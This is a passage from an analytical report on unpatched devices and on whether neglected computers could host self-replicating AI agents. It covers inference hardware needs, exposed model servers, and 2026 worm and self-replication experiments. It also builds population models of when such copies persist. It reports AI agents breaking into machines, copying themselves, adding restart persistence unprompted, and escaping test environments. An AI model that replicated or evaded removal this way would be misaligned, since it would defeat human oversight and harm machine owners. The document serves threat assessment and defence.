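Agencies also can't remove equipment they don't know about. The White House budget office required agencies to inventory their connected devices by September 2024. Only three had an inventory that December, and 15 of 22 had one by September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). When the housing department introduced a new tracking system, it found more than 160 connected devices that the old one had missed.

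Directive 26-02 does not apply to home routers and cameras, which made up most of the unsupported devices in Wang and colleagues' census. Owners of these devices get only advice. In May 2025 the FBI warned that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer received updates, and told owners to replace unsupported routers "if possible". WaterISAC's *Cyber Criminal Services Target End-of-Life Routers to Launch Attacks* summarises a companion notice that listed models two criminal proxy services were targeting. As a cheaper alternative to replacement, the notice suggested turning off remote administration and rebooting the router.

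Such warnings probably have little effect on the retirement rate. In the Dutch-led quarantine experiment by Çetin and colleagues, even emailing customers with a confirmed infection made no measurable difference. A general announcement is easier to miss, and readers must first find out which model they own.

A network operator can retire devices without persuading their owners by ending the service the devices depend on. When AT&T switched off its 3G mobile network in February 2022, phones and alarm systems that relied on it lost their connection. The change from copper telephone lines to fibre could also disconnect some old routers. The D-Link DSL-2640B, the most common long-unsupported model in Wang and colleagues' count, uses a telephone line and will go offline when the provider closes that line. A camera in the same house would stay online by connecting through the new router.

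### Who pays, and what happens to the old hardware

Under a replacement order, the owner pays for the new device unless someone else agrees to. A household that can't afford a new router will keep the old one, even if the FBI advises replacing it, and cutting off the household's connection could leave it without access to work or emergency services. Subsidies are the obvious way to address this. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the US government reimburses small telecom companies for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. However, that programme was a response to the risk of spying rather than to missing patches, and it doesn't pay households.

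A subsidy for home devices could start with a few very common old models, such as the DSL-2640B. Replacing every unit of that model that Wang and colleagues counted would cost about $6 million at an assumed price of $50 each, plus delivery and help with installation. Owners would have to hand in their old routers, because some would otherwise sell them or give them away, putting them back into use.

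Early replacement also turns working hardware into electronic waste. Longer support avoids some of this waste by letting people keep a device safely for more of its natural life. Another option is open firmware, which volunteers or companies can maintain after the maker has stopped. The EU's Act encourages but doesn't require makers to release their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that promises to keep fixing flaws.

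Open firmware will secure only some old devices. OpenWrt, a widely used version for routers, no longer supports models with only 4 megabytes of storage or 32 megabytes of memory. The owner must also install it and keep it up to date, and most owners of neglected routers have never installed an ordinary update. Replacement firmware can become outdated too, as the botnet that infected routers running DD-WRT shows. Open firmware is more promising for internet providers and refurbishers, who can update many identical routers at once.

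Support rules also depend on the maker staying in business. Under the European Union's Act, a firm that closes must warn the authorities in advance and, as far as possible, its customers, but nobody automatically takes over its duty to write patches. A law could require makers to deposit their source code with a third party in case they close, although someone would still have to pay for the patches.

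The remaining objection is that EU law can't stop sales of vulnerable devices in China, Russia or India, where most of Mozi's infections were. It may also miss some imports sold in Europe. An online marketplace that only connects buyers with sellers has none of the duties of a maker, importer or distributor under the Act, and a national authority may have trouble reaching a small seller abroad.

Even so, a law that most sellers obey could make botnets much smaller, because in the epidemic model a small inflow of vulnerable products can sustain only a small botnet.

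## Could an AI model run on unmaintained devices?

A capable language model needs hundreds of times more memory than Mirai's infected cameras and video recorders have, so most of the hosts described so far could at best relay traffic for it. Some much more powerful machines also go without updates, and those would be more useful to an AI replicator.

### What inference needs

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training has set. A machine has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed, and the space they take up is

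memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits each, a form of quantisation, cuts the model's size to a quarter with a modest loss of accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters then takes 13.5 GB, and one with 1.5 billion takes 0.75 GB. The operating system and the model's working data also need some memory.

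A model writes its output one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token the processor has to read the weights from memory again, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

For example, the Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, can read about 17 GB per second from memory, so it can generate at most 23 tokens per second with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (17 ÷ 0.75). Models that use only some of their weights for each token have a higher limit, but the machine still has to keep all the weights in memory.

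### Which machines can hold a model

Two recent studies measured how fast cheap boards run small models. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) tested 25 open-weight models on three boards. *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) tested four small platforms, some of which had a GPU (a processor that runs large models fast) or another AI accelerator. Both studies mainly used 4-bit models.

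The table combines their measurements with limits calculated from the two formulas. The memory sizes for the camera and the TV box are assumed values for cheap products. The router is one of the old models that OpenWrt no longer supports, and the PC matches one that a commenter described under Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure*.

| Machine | Memory | Largest 4-bit model that could fit | Speed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
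|---|---|---|---|
| IP camera | 64 MB | 0.13 billion parameters | Does not fit |
| Old home router | 32 MB | 0.06 billion | Does not fit |
| Android TV box | 2 GB | 4 billion | No measurement |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 4 GB | 8 billion | Usually under 5 tokens/s |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | 16 billion | 0.3 tokens/s in one study, 5 to 15 in the other |
| Jetson Orin Nano, a board with a small GPU | 8 GB | 16 billion | About 9 tokens/s |
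| PC with a 2012 processor | 8 GB | 16 billion | At most 34 tokens/s |
| Server with one large GPU | 80 GB | 160 billion | At most about 2,700 tokens/s |

The model sizes assume that the weights fill the entire memory, so the largest practical models are smaller. The speeds for the PC and the server are upper limits for memory bandwidths of 25.6 and roughly 2,000 GB per second. Real machines can be much slower. The Jetson's bandwidth of 102 GB per second would allow 136 tokens per second, 15 times the speed it achieved.

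The two studies' speeds for the Raspberry Pi 5 differ by a factor of more than ten, although both ran 4-bit models with the same program, Ollama. Renney and colleagues included the time the board takes to read the prompt, which explains little of the gap. Heat may explain more. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) notes that speeds on these boards are sensitive to sustained heat, and Nguyen and Nguyen monitored their boards for slowdowns from overheating. Nguyen and Nguyen's higher figure is more plausible, because the Jetson reached 4 to 7 tokens per second in the other study even without its GPU, on a CPU not very different from the Pi's.

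Small devices may not stay this limited. Renney and colleagues also tested a $100 module, 54 millimetres square, with 4 GB of memory and a built-in AI accelerator. It produced about 2.5 tokens per second with 1.5-billion-parameter models and drew about 1.4 watts. If makers start putting such chips in ordinary cameras, some of the cameras that lose support in the 2030s could run a small model themselves.

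### What a small model could do as an agent

Neither speed study tested agents, which carry out a task by choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. Nguyen and Nguyen used prompts such as a request for a short paper on American history, and they did not measure the quality of the answers. They recommend the Raspberry Pi 4 for simple jobs such as interpreting commands and summarising text. A very small model could perhaps recognise a type of router and pick a matching login, but Mirai spread without using a model.

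Breaking into many different machines takes a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in 37% of attempts. Real agents can correct some errors, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why a model that does well on single questions can still fail at long tasks.

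The device's speed also determines how long each attack takes. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that their experimental worm needed hundreds of model calls per target. Assuming 300 calls that each generate 300 tokens, one target would require 90,000 tokens. Generating them would take 2.5 hours on a board that produces 10 tokens per second and about three and a half days on one that produces 0.3 tokens per second, not counting the time to read each prompt.

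Their worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the model weights in a replication test by the research group Palisade took up about 119 GB. That is too much even for the GPU server in the table.

### Splitting one model across many weak devices

In principle, weak devices could pool their memory. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, so each device could hold a small part of the model and pass its results to the next device. The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB, so it would need 135 devices with 100 MB free on each. The camera and the router in the table don't have that much memory, so this example assumes better hardware.

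Each token has to pass through all 135 devices in turn. If every hop over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 6.75 seconds. The model can't start on the next token until this one is finished, so 90,000 tokens would take seven days. This leaves out the time for the calculations. If each device reads its 100 MB from memory at 1 GB per second, every token takes another 13.5 seconds.

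The chain could work on many texts at once, like an assembly line, which would greatly increase its total output. That would help with sending thousands of unrelated messages, but it wouldn't speed up an agent that has to see the result of one action before choosing the next.

Devices would also keep dropping out. With Mozi's mean infection lifetime of 41 hours, the first of 135 randomly chosen devices would drop out after about 18 minutes (41 hours ÷ 135). By then the chain would have produced some 160 tokens, about a paragraph of text. With Hajime's mean of 97 hours, the first dropout would come after about 43 minutes and 380 tokens.

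The work could continue after a device was lost if a spare held the same part of the model. The spare would also need the lost device's working data for the text so far, so the chain would have to store copies of that data or process the text again. Keeping a spare for every device would bring the total to 270 devices. A replacement without the weights would first have to download 100 MB of them, which would take 80 seconds at 10 megabits per second but much longer on a poor connection. Enough spares might keep the chain running, but they would not make it faster.

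Petals, a system researchers released in 2022, shows that splitting a model across the internet can work under better conditions. Its developers reported about one token per second for a model with 176 billion parameters. Participants provided GPUs with gigabytes of memory each, so each token passed through far fewer machines, and the software could switch to another machine when one left.

Guan and colleagues used a simpler arrangement in their isolated test network, where captured machines with GPUs ran the whole model and answered requests from weaker devices. A camera needs very little memory to take part this way, but it is useless to the worm if no stronger machine is available.

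### PCs that lost Windows 10 support

The largest group of stronger machines is PCs running Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended standard support in October 2025. Windows Latest (2026) reports 1.6 billion active Windows PCs, but Microsoft does not publish how many run each version. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Windows 10 ran on 16.9% of the machines monitored by the asset-tracking company Lansweeper, which are mostly in businesses. Tom's Hardware cites a share of 26.3% in early 2026 from the web-traffic service StatCounter. HP told investors in May 2026 that roughly 30% of its installed base still used Windows 10.

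If 17% to 30% of all Windows PCs still run Windows 10, that is 270 to 480 million PCs. Sims, in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027*, cites Dell's figure of about one billion Windows 10 PCs at the end of 2025. The number can hardly have fallen by more than half within a few months, so at least one of these estimates is probably far off.

Many of these PCs can still get patches. Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026) reports that Microsoft has extended its security updates for consumers until 12 October 2027. Owners have to enrol, and the updates are free if they sync their settings with Microsoft and otherwise cost $30 or 1,000 reward points. According to Slashdot, 14% of the Windows 10 machines in Lansweeper's data had applied extended updates. This figure covers only Windows 10 machines, but Windows Latest treats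 it as 14% of all PCs, which would leave only about 2% unpatched.

Not all of the other 86% are never-patched devices. Some run special editions that Microsoft still supports, and most of the others could upgrade to Windows 11. Libeer found that only 2.8% of the Windows 10 machines had hardware that ruled out the upgrade. Home PCs may well be older than business PCs, though, and Sims reports that hundreds of millions of PCs worldwide do not meet the requirements for Windows 11.

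Because owners can replace the software and keep the PC, Windows 10 can disappear much faster than the hardware. In Lansweeper's data, its share fell from the low-to-mid 40s when support ended to 16.9% nine months later. That is a half-life of about seven months, compared with three and a half years for devices that leave only when they are replaced, after five years on average. The share was 18.6% in June, so the latest figure is a relative drop of 9% in about a month, nearly as fast as before, although Libeer thinks migration has now become very slow. PCs that can't run Windows 11 will probably stay on Windows 10 longer, especially since a memory shortage has made new PCs more expensive.

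A PC with 8 GB of memory could run a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though at the bandwidth in the table it would produce at most seven tokens per second. Gaming PCs would be better hosts because they often have a GPU. PC Gamer's *6 months after Windows 10 was put to pasture* reports that 25.5% of users of the games service Steam still used Windows 10.

Most home PCs sit behind a router that blocks unexpected connections from outside, so malware that scans the internet as Mirai did can't reach them directly. People also switch their PCs off, and none of these surveys measured how many hours a day the remaining Windows 10 machines run.

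### Forgotten servers

A forgotten server in a data centre or laboratory would make a better host than a home PC, since it runs day and night on a fast connection. No reliable count of such servers exists. A scan can show that a server responds and runs old software, but not that its owner has forgotten it.

Rented servers with GPUs probably don't stay forgotten for long, because the renter gets a large bill every month. A machine that a university bought outright has no such bill, so it could run unnoticed for years. We can only guess how often that happens.

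### Model servers open to anyone

Servers that already run AI models and accept requests from strangers are easier to count. Most of the counts cover Ollama, the program used in both board studies. It has no built-in password. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but another common way of installing it can open it to the internet. Anyone who finds such a server can use its models and load new ones without breaking in. This access alone doesn't give them control of the whole machine, although some older versions have flaws that do.

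For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet for these servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025, a peak of 16,821 that April, and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year, they saw 152,137 different addresses.

Other published totals are higher. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 hosts, but over 293 days rather than at one time. NewMaxx (2026) cites a May 2026 estimate by the security company Cyera of roughly 300,000 exposed servers, almost 20 times the last daily count by Xu and colleagues. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference, so Cyera may have counted over a longer period or used a different method. The daily count is more useful for estimating how many hosts a replicator could find at a given time.

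Most of the addresses were exposed only briefly. Xu and colleagues saw half of them on five days or fewer and 26.4% on a single day, while 10.3% appeared on at least 90 days. The average was about 32 days (4.8 million daily sightings ÷ 152,137 addresses). The servers may stay exposed longer than their addresses do, because a home connection or a restarted cloud server can get a new address.

SentinelLABS found a similar split. It saw 36% of hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. That core is larger than the highest daily count Xu and colleagues recorded, so these hosts were probably not all online at once. Of all the hosts it saw, SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 as capable, and these were available 87% of the time on average.

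Few operators seem to update these servers. For each of the five known flaws Xu and colleagues studied, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later ran a fixed one. The true rates could be higher, since an address that appears for five days leaves little time to observe an upgrade. Fixed versions spread mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

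Neither study measured the servers' hardware directly, but the installed models give some idea of it. SentinelLABS found models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 26% of hosts, more than any other size range, and most of the quantised models used 4-bit formats. A 14-billion-parameter model takes 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Ollama also works without a GPU, so some of the servers may run such models slowly.

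Many of these servers are easier to shut down than a neglected camera. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five networks with the most exposure all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, which can warn a customer or disconnect a server. SentinelLABS places 32% to 56% of hosts, depending on the classification, in telecom and home networks, where it is harder to find someone who can act.

The Ollama counts don't include every exposed AI service. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found missing access controls in public AI services built with several programs. Home routers, however, add almost nothing to the total. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) scanned devices at the edge of IPv6 networks and confirmed one exposed Ollama server among them.

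Xu and colleagues found about 13,000 open model servers on an average day. Wang and colleagues' 2021 census listed about 2.17 million unsupported routers and cameras, roughly 160 for each open model server.

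## What have experiments with self-replicating AI agents shown about hosts?

To gain a host, an AI replicator has to break into a machine, copy a model of many gigabytes to it and get the model running there. Until 2026, researchers had mostly tested these steps separately. RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. The five models they tested succeeded at many tasks, but the team concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

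Models were improving quickly, though. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that success in replication tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also describe an experiment by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in which an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts. Pan's team had given the model access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in. In 2026, studies by Guan and colleagues and by Air's team at Palisade required models to break in first.

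### A worm in a simulated company network

Guan and colleagues built a network of 33 virtual machines and planted at least one known flaw or weak setting in each. Five of the machines represented servers with GPUs. The others were 20 ordinary Linux machines, four Windows machines and four simulated connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. In each of 15 runs, the team released the worm from one machine and let it run for seven days without help.

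On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies, and the longest line of descent averaged five generations. Only 306 of the 954 attack attempts across all the runs (32%) produced a new copy, and the most common cause of failure was an error in the attack code that the model wrote. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from several machines at once.

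The table, calculated from the team's results for each machine, shows how often each kind was compromised. One GPU machine was set up wrongly in ten runs, so the table includes only its other five runs.

| Kind of machine | Number in the network | Times taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | 5 | 56 of 65 | 86% |
| Connected devices | 4 | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Other Linux machines | 20 | 200 of 300 | 67% |
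| Windows machines | 4 | 31 of 60 | 52% |

These differences depend on which flaws the researchers planted, so they don't show that GPU servers are easy targets in general. The connected devices were virtual machines running an ordinary small version of Linux. A real camera may lack the memory or software that the worm's own program needs, even if the model runs elsewhere. Guan and colleagues had to write installation tools because the model kept making errors when setting up its software on minimal systems. BrickerBot reportedly failed on most XiongMai recorders for a similar reason.

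The worm is designed to use captured GPU servers to process requests from weaker machines, but in the 15 main runs, the five machines standing in for GPU servers had no GPUs. The team owned 30 GPUs and ran all the experiments in parallel, so a shared pool outside the simulated network processed every request. Each copy passed its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which was connected to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have stopped every copy, so these runs did not test the team's claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

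The team tested the missing step separately by giving the agent full access to the five machines, this time with real GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts, the agent got a model running on the machine and launched a copy of itself that used that model. A copy that relied on the shared pool was easier to install and worked in 30 of the 32.

The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. It spread far more slowly than Mirai because it made hundreds of model calls for each target. A worm that starts with a single GPU might take even longer, because the shared pool could answer about ten requests at a time for each run. Guan and colleagues note that the slow spread gives defenders more time to react, though they expect the spread to get faster as models and hardware improve.

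An AI worm could also have a much larger host pool than Mirai, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of logins or flaws. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Such a worm could therefore have more and more ways into an unsupported device as the device ages.

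### Copying a whole model to a new server

Air and colleagues gave their agents a narrower task. Each agent started on one server and received the address of another, which ran a deliberately vulnerable web application. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its supporting software across, and start them. The team counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Opus models, OpenAI's GPT models and the open-weight Qwen family. Some models often refused the task, so the table gives success rates with and without refusals.

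| Model acting as the agent | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure is for Claude installing a different model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, whose weights take up about 119 GB. Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse.

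For several models, breaking in was easier than getting a copy to run. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies. The largest Qwen model gained control in 30 of 47 attempts and produced nine working copies. Qwen agents that failed after breaking in typically did so because the transfer timed out or the task was too long for the model's working memory.

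The copies could also attack servers, but less reliably. Copies of the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server and 6% on a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and, after a single instruction, copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Palisade had rented all these servers, each with an 80 GB GPU, and put a security flaw in every target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into.

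Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. Shipment figures don't show how many of these GPUs are neglected or reachable from the internet, and owners probably watch such expensive hardware more closely than they would an old router.

### What Palisade's simulator assumes

Palisade also built a public simulator to show how quickly such copies could multiply. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator uses the measured success rates and copying times, lets every copy make more copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In this simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours.

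That corresponds to a growth rate of ln(13,000) ÷ 12, or 0.79 per hour, and a doubling time of 53 minutes. The assumptions The Decoder lists don't include any removal of copies. If copies disappeared at a constant rate γ, the number after t hours would be

e^((0.79 − γ)t).

If copies lasted 41 hours on average, as Mozi infections did, the removal rate γ would be 0.024 per hour, and there would be about 9,700 copies after twelve hours instead of 13,000. To stop the growth entirely, defenders would have to remove each copy within 76 minutes on average (1 ÷ 0.79 hours). Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

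Assuming an unlimited supply of targets affects the result much more than leaving out removals. Thirteen thousand copies would need about as many machines as the open Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues found on an average day, and probably few of those servers could hold a 119 GB model. Growth would slow long before reaching that number as suitable targets became scarce. Palisade's researchers describe the result as an upper limit.

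### What outside experts doubted

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the result to look much less frightening under even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 GB to every new host would be conspicuous. In Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026), the security expert Michał Woźniak similarly sees no realistic danger to secure company networks or banks for now, because the researchers had planted the flaws that the AI exploited.

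Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy to break into and had no defences, but say that AI agents are getting better at breaking in and that their own contribution is the copying that follows. They also argue that a copy might not stand out on machines that run AI models, where large transfers are routine. Each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, which leaves little time to respond.

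O'Reilly's point about traffic is strongest for a monitored office network. Few people monitor a home network, but a slow connection would be an obstacle there. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sending the 119 GB of weights takes about 13 hours. In some runs, however, the infected machine didn't have to send the weights, because the agent decided by itself to download them to the target from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models.

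Woźniak's objection is weaker for never-patched devices, but most of those are far too small to run a model. The experiments used machines that were both easy to break into and powerful, and it is unknown how often real machines are both.

Jeff Watkins, a consultant interviewed by Live Science, said the agents had carried out fairly standard intrusion steps. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much hardware. He worried more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Air and colleagues agree that a rogue frontier model would face extra barriers, such as obtaining its own weights, but they suggest it might get around some of them by installing a smaller model.

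Guan and colleagues left out features that would hide their worm, to limit the risk of misuse, and they warn that an attacker could add them. They also call their network a worst case because every machine could reach every other. In a real company, vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-protected ones, and internal barriers could keep the worm from reaching many of them.

### Removal, survival and motive

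In a comment on the worm, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that some AI agents might end up living off infrastructure beyond human control. To do that, copies would have to survive people's attempts to remove them, which neither team tested. Nobody defended the network in Guan and colleagues' experiment, and their runs lasted a week. Palisade ended its international demonstration after three copies.

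An accident in Guan and colleagues' laboratory comes closest to a test of removal. In one run, the team mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which spread through the network again. The passwords made this second spread unusually easy, and the team left the run out of its main results. Still, the second spread resembles the way Mirai reinfects cameras after a reboot.

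The team had not given the worm a way to survive a reboot. In two other runs, the agent arranged for its program to restart automatically without being told to. The researchers removed these arrangements when they appeared, so they did not measure how much longer the copies would have lasted.

Neither team used real unsupported devices. Guan and colleagues' network included some old software, such as Windows Server 2008 R2, which the worm took over in 8 of the 15 runs. But a virtual machine can't show how well a worn router with little memory would run the worm's software, or how long its owner would leave it plugged in.

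Both teams also told their agents to spread. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether models would do so without such an instruction. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but in an experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and came under pressure in their work. Even if models never replicate without being told to, a criminal could release a replicator deliberately, as criminals already do with ordinary worms.

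### Incidents outside the laboratory

In May 2026 O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that copied a locally run language model from machine to machine. Qubit reported that an Alibaba agent called Rome broke out of its own system in March 2026 to mine cryptocurrency on outside servers. Live Science describes what appears to be the same incident but traces it to a December 2025 study. Neither account mentions copies of the model or a lasting presence on other people's machines. Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted test environment, but Air and colleagues note that it did not replicate. These accounts date from May 2026, so they don't cover any later cases.

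That October, Anthropic warned that AI models might soon replicate themselves. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers this threat less novel than it seems. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, says the warning extends to small devices outside data centres. The 2026 experiments did not include such devices, since both teams ran their open-weight models on GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory. Air and colleagues expect Qwen3.6-27B to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, which would let some gaming PCs host it, but they did not test it on one.

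## Could unmaintained compute keep an AI replicator population alive?

Mirai's history suggests a simple argument about AI replicators:

1. Unmaintained machines are numerous.
2. They stay vulnerable for years because nobody patches them.
3. An AI replicator can use them.
4. Therefore, people will remove the replicator only as fast as they replace the hardware.

For the conclusion to follow, the premises have to be true of the same machines. At present they mostly aren't.

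### Testing the argument

Unmaintained machines are numerous, but machines that can run a capable model around the clock are much rarer. Wang and colleagues' census listed roughly 160 unsupported routers and cameras for each open model server that Xu and colleagues found on an average day. Many of those servers are probably too small for the models in the 2026 experiments. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs.

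The more powerful machines also tend to be exposed for less time. Routers and cameras can remain vulnerable for a decade, but Windows 10's share in Lansweeper's data halved in about seven months, and the addresses of open model servers were exposed for about 32 days on average. An AI worm may have more time than these figures suggest, because it doesn't depend on a single flaw. The worm that Guan and colleagues built also exploits reused passwords and faulty settings, so a fully patched server could still be open to it.

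Whether a replicator can use a machine depends on the job. A router can pass on traffic and scan for targets, but it can't run the model. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect military AI agents to install themselves in full only where they find enough computing power, for example on idle GPU clusters or neglected cryptocurrency farms. On other machines they would leave a loader, a program of a few kilobytes that can fetch more software later. The mining farms may be less useful than they sound, because many mining cards have 12 GB of memory or less and several would have to share one model.

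The conclusion doesn't quite hold even for Mirai. Hardware replacement determines how fast the pool of vulnerable devices shrinks, but individual infections end long before the device is replaced, so the botnet survives only by reinfecting the same devices.

An AI replicator would also have to recapture the machines it lost, which takes far more work than the few login attempts Mirai needs. An owner who finds an intruder on an expensive GPU server will probably also close the way it got in, whereas most owners of infected cameras never notice the infection.

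### A model with two kinds of host

The one-host model has to change if only some hosts can run the AI model. The version below uses invented figures to show which quantities matter, and it does not come from a published study.

A GPU host is an infected machine that runs the model. A relay is an infected machine that can act only when a GPU host answers its requests. G is the number of GPU hosts, b is the number of new GPU hosts that each one gains per day, and δ is the rate at which owners or defenders remove them. The number of GPU hosts then changes at the rate

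dG/dt = (b − δ)G.

A GPU host lasts 1/δ days on average, so it gains an average of b/δ successors before somebody removes it. This average corresponds to R0 in the one-host model, so the population dies out if b/δ is below 1.

Suppose GPU hosts last ten days on average, so δ is 0.1, and each host attacks three machines a day. If one in ten of those machines has a suitable GPU and 30% of the attacks succeed, each host produces b = 3 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.09 new GPU hosts a day, or 0.9 over its lifetime. The population shrinks by 1% a day and halves about every 69 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.01).

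The table starts with 1,000 GPU hosts and 100,000 relays. It assumes that the relays stay infected until their owners replace them, after five years on average, and that no new relays join.

| Time | GPU hosts | Relays |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 69 days | 500 | 96,000 |
| 1 year | 26 | 82,000 |
| 2 years | Fewer than 1 | 67,000 |

After two years, the last GPU host is probably gone, but two thirds of the relays remain. Even if the relays lasted 50 years, the GPU hosts would disappear just as quickly.

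Relays can still help GPU hosts find successors. Scanning doesn't require a model, so relays could search for servers that run AI software and report their addresses. If this raised the share of targets with a suitable GPU from 10% to 12%, each GPU host would gain 1.08 successors on average and the population would grow slowly.

A small change in removal time can have the same effect. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. If that were the median lifetime of a GPU host instead of the mean, and the removal rate were constant, the mean would be 14.4 days (10 ÷ ln 2). Each host would then gain 1.3 successors, and the population would double about every 34 days. The ten-day figure comes from intrusions that somebody eventually detected, so it doesn't measure how long an AI replicator would last on a neglected server.

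Those neglected servers could determine whether the population survives. Suppose nine in ten GPU hosts have attentive owners, who remove the copy after five days on average, and the tenth is a forgotten machine on which a copy lasts 200 days. Half of all copies would disappear within about four days, but the mean lifetime would be 24.5 days (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200), so each copy would leave an average of 2.2 successors. If every owner were attentive, the average would be only 0.45.

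These examples all assume that the replicator doesn't run out of targets. If owners secure their servers after finding a copy, b falls as the outbreak continues, and the population needs a steady supply of newly connected GPU servers to survive.

### Restarting an outbreak

The lifetime of relays becomes important if they carry a fixed program that can attack machines without the model's help, as Mirai did. Suppose that the relays together capture s new GPU hosts a day and install a model on them. The equation becomes

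dG/dt = (b − δ)G + s,

and the number of GPU hosts settles at s/(δ − b). With the original figures, one captured GPU host every ten days (s = 0.1) maintains an average of ten GPU hosts, even though each gains only 0.9 successors. The population can then last for as long as the relays keep finding GPU machines.

The fixed program could be small, because it could download an open-weight model after capturing a suitable machine. It could also use a model server that someone else has left open, which wouldn't require breaking in. But a fixed program has a fixed list of attacks, and owners of GPU servers are more likely to install patches than owners of cameras. Over the years, s would probably fall unless a surviving GPU host or a person updated the program.

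The relays don't lose access to a model each time a GPU host disappears, because Guan and colleagues designed their worm to fall back on model services it had set up earlier. In such a network, the relays would become inactive only after defenders had found the last working service, and a single new service could reactivate them.

A person can restart an outbreak more easily. A criminal who keeps a copy of the replicator can release it again whenever it dies out, so the population could last as long as somebody finds it useful.

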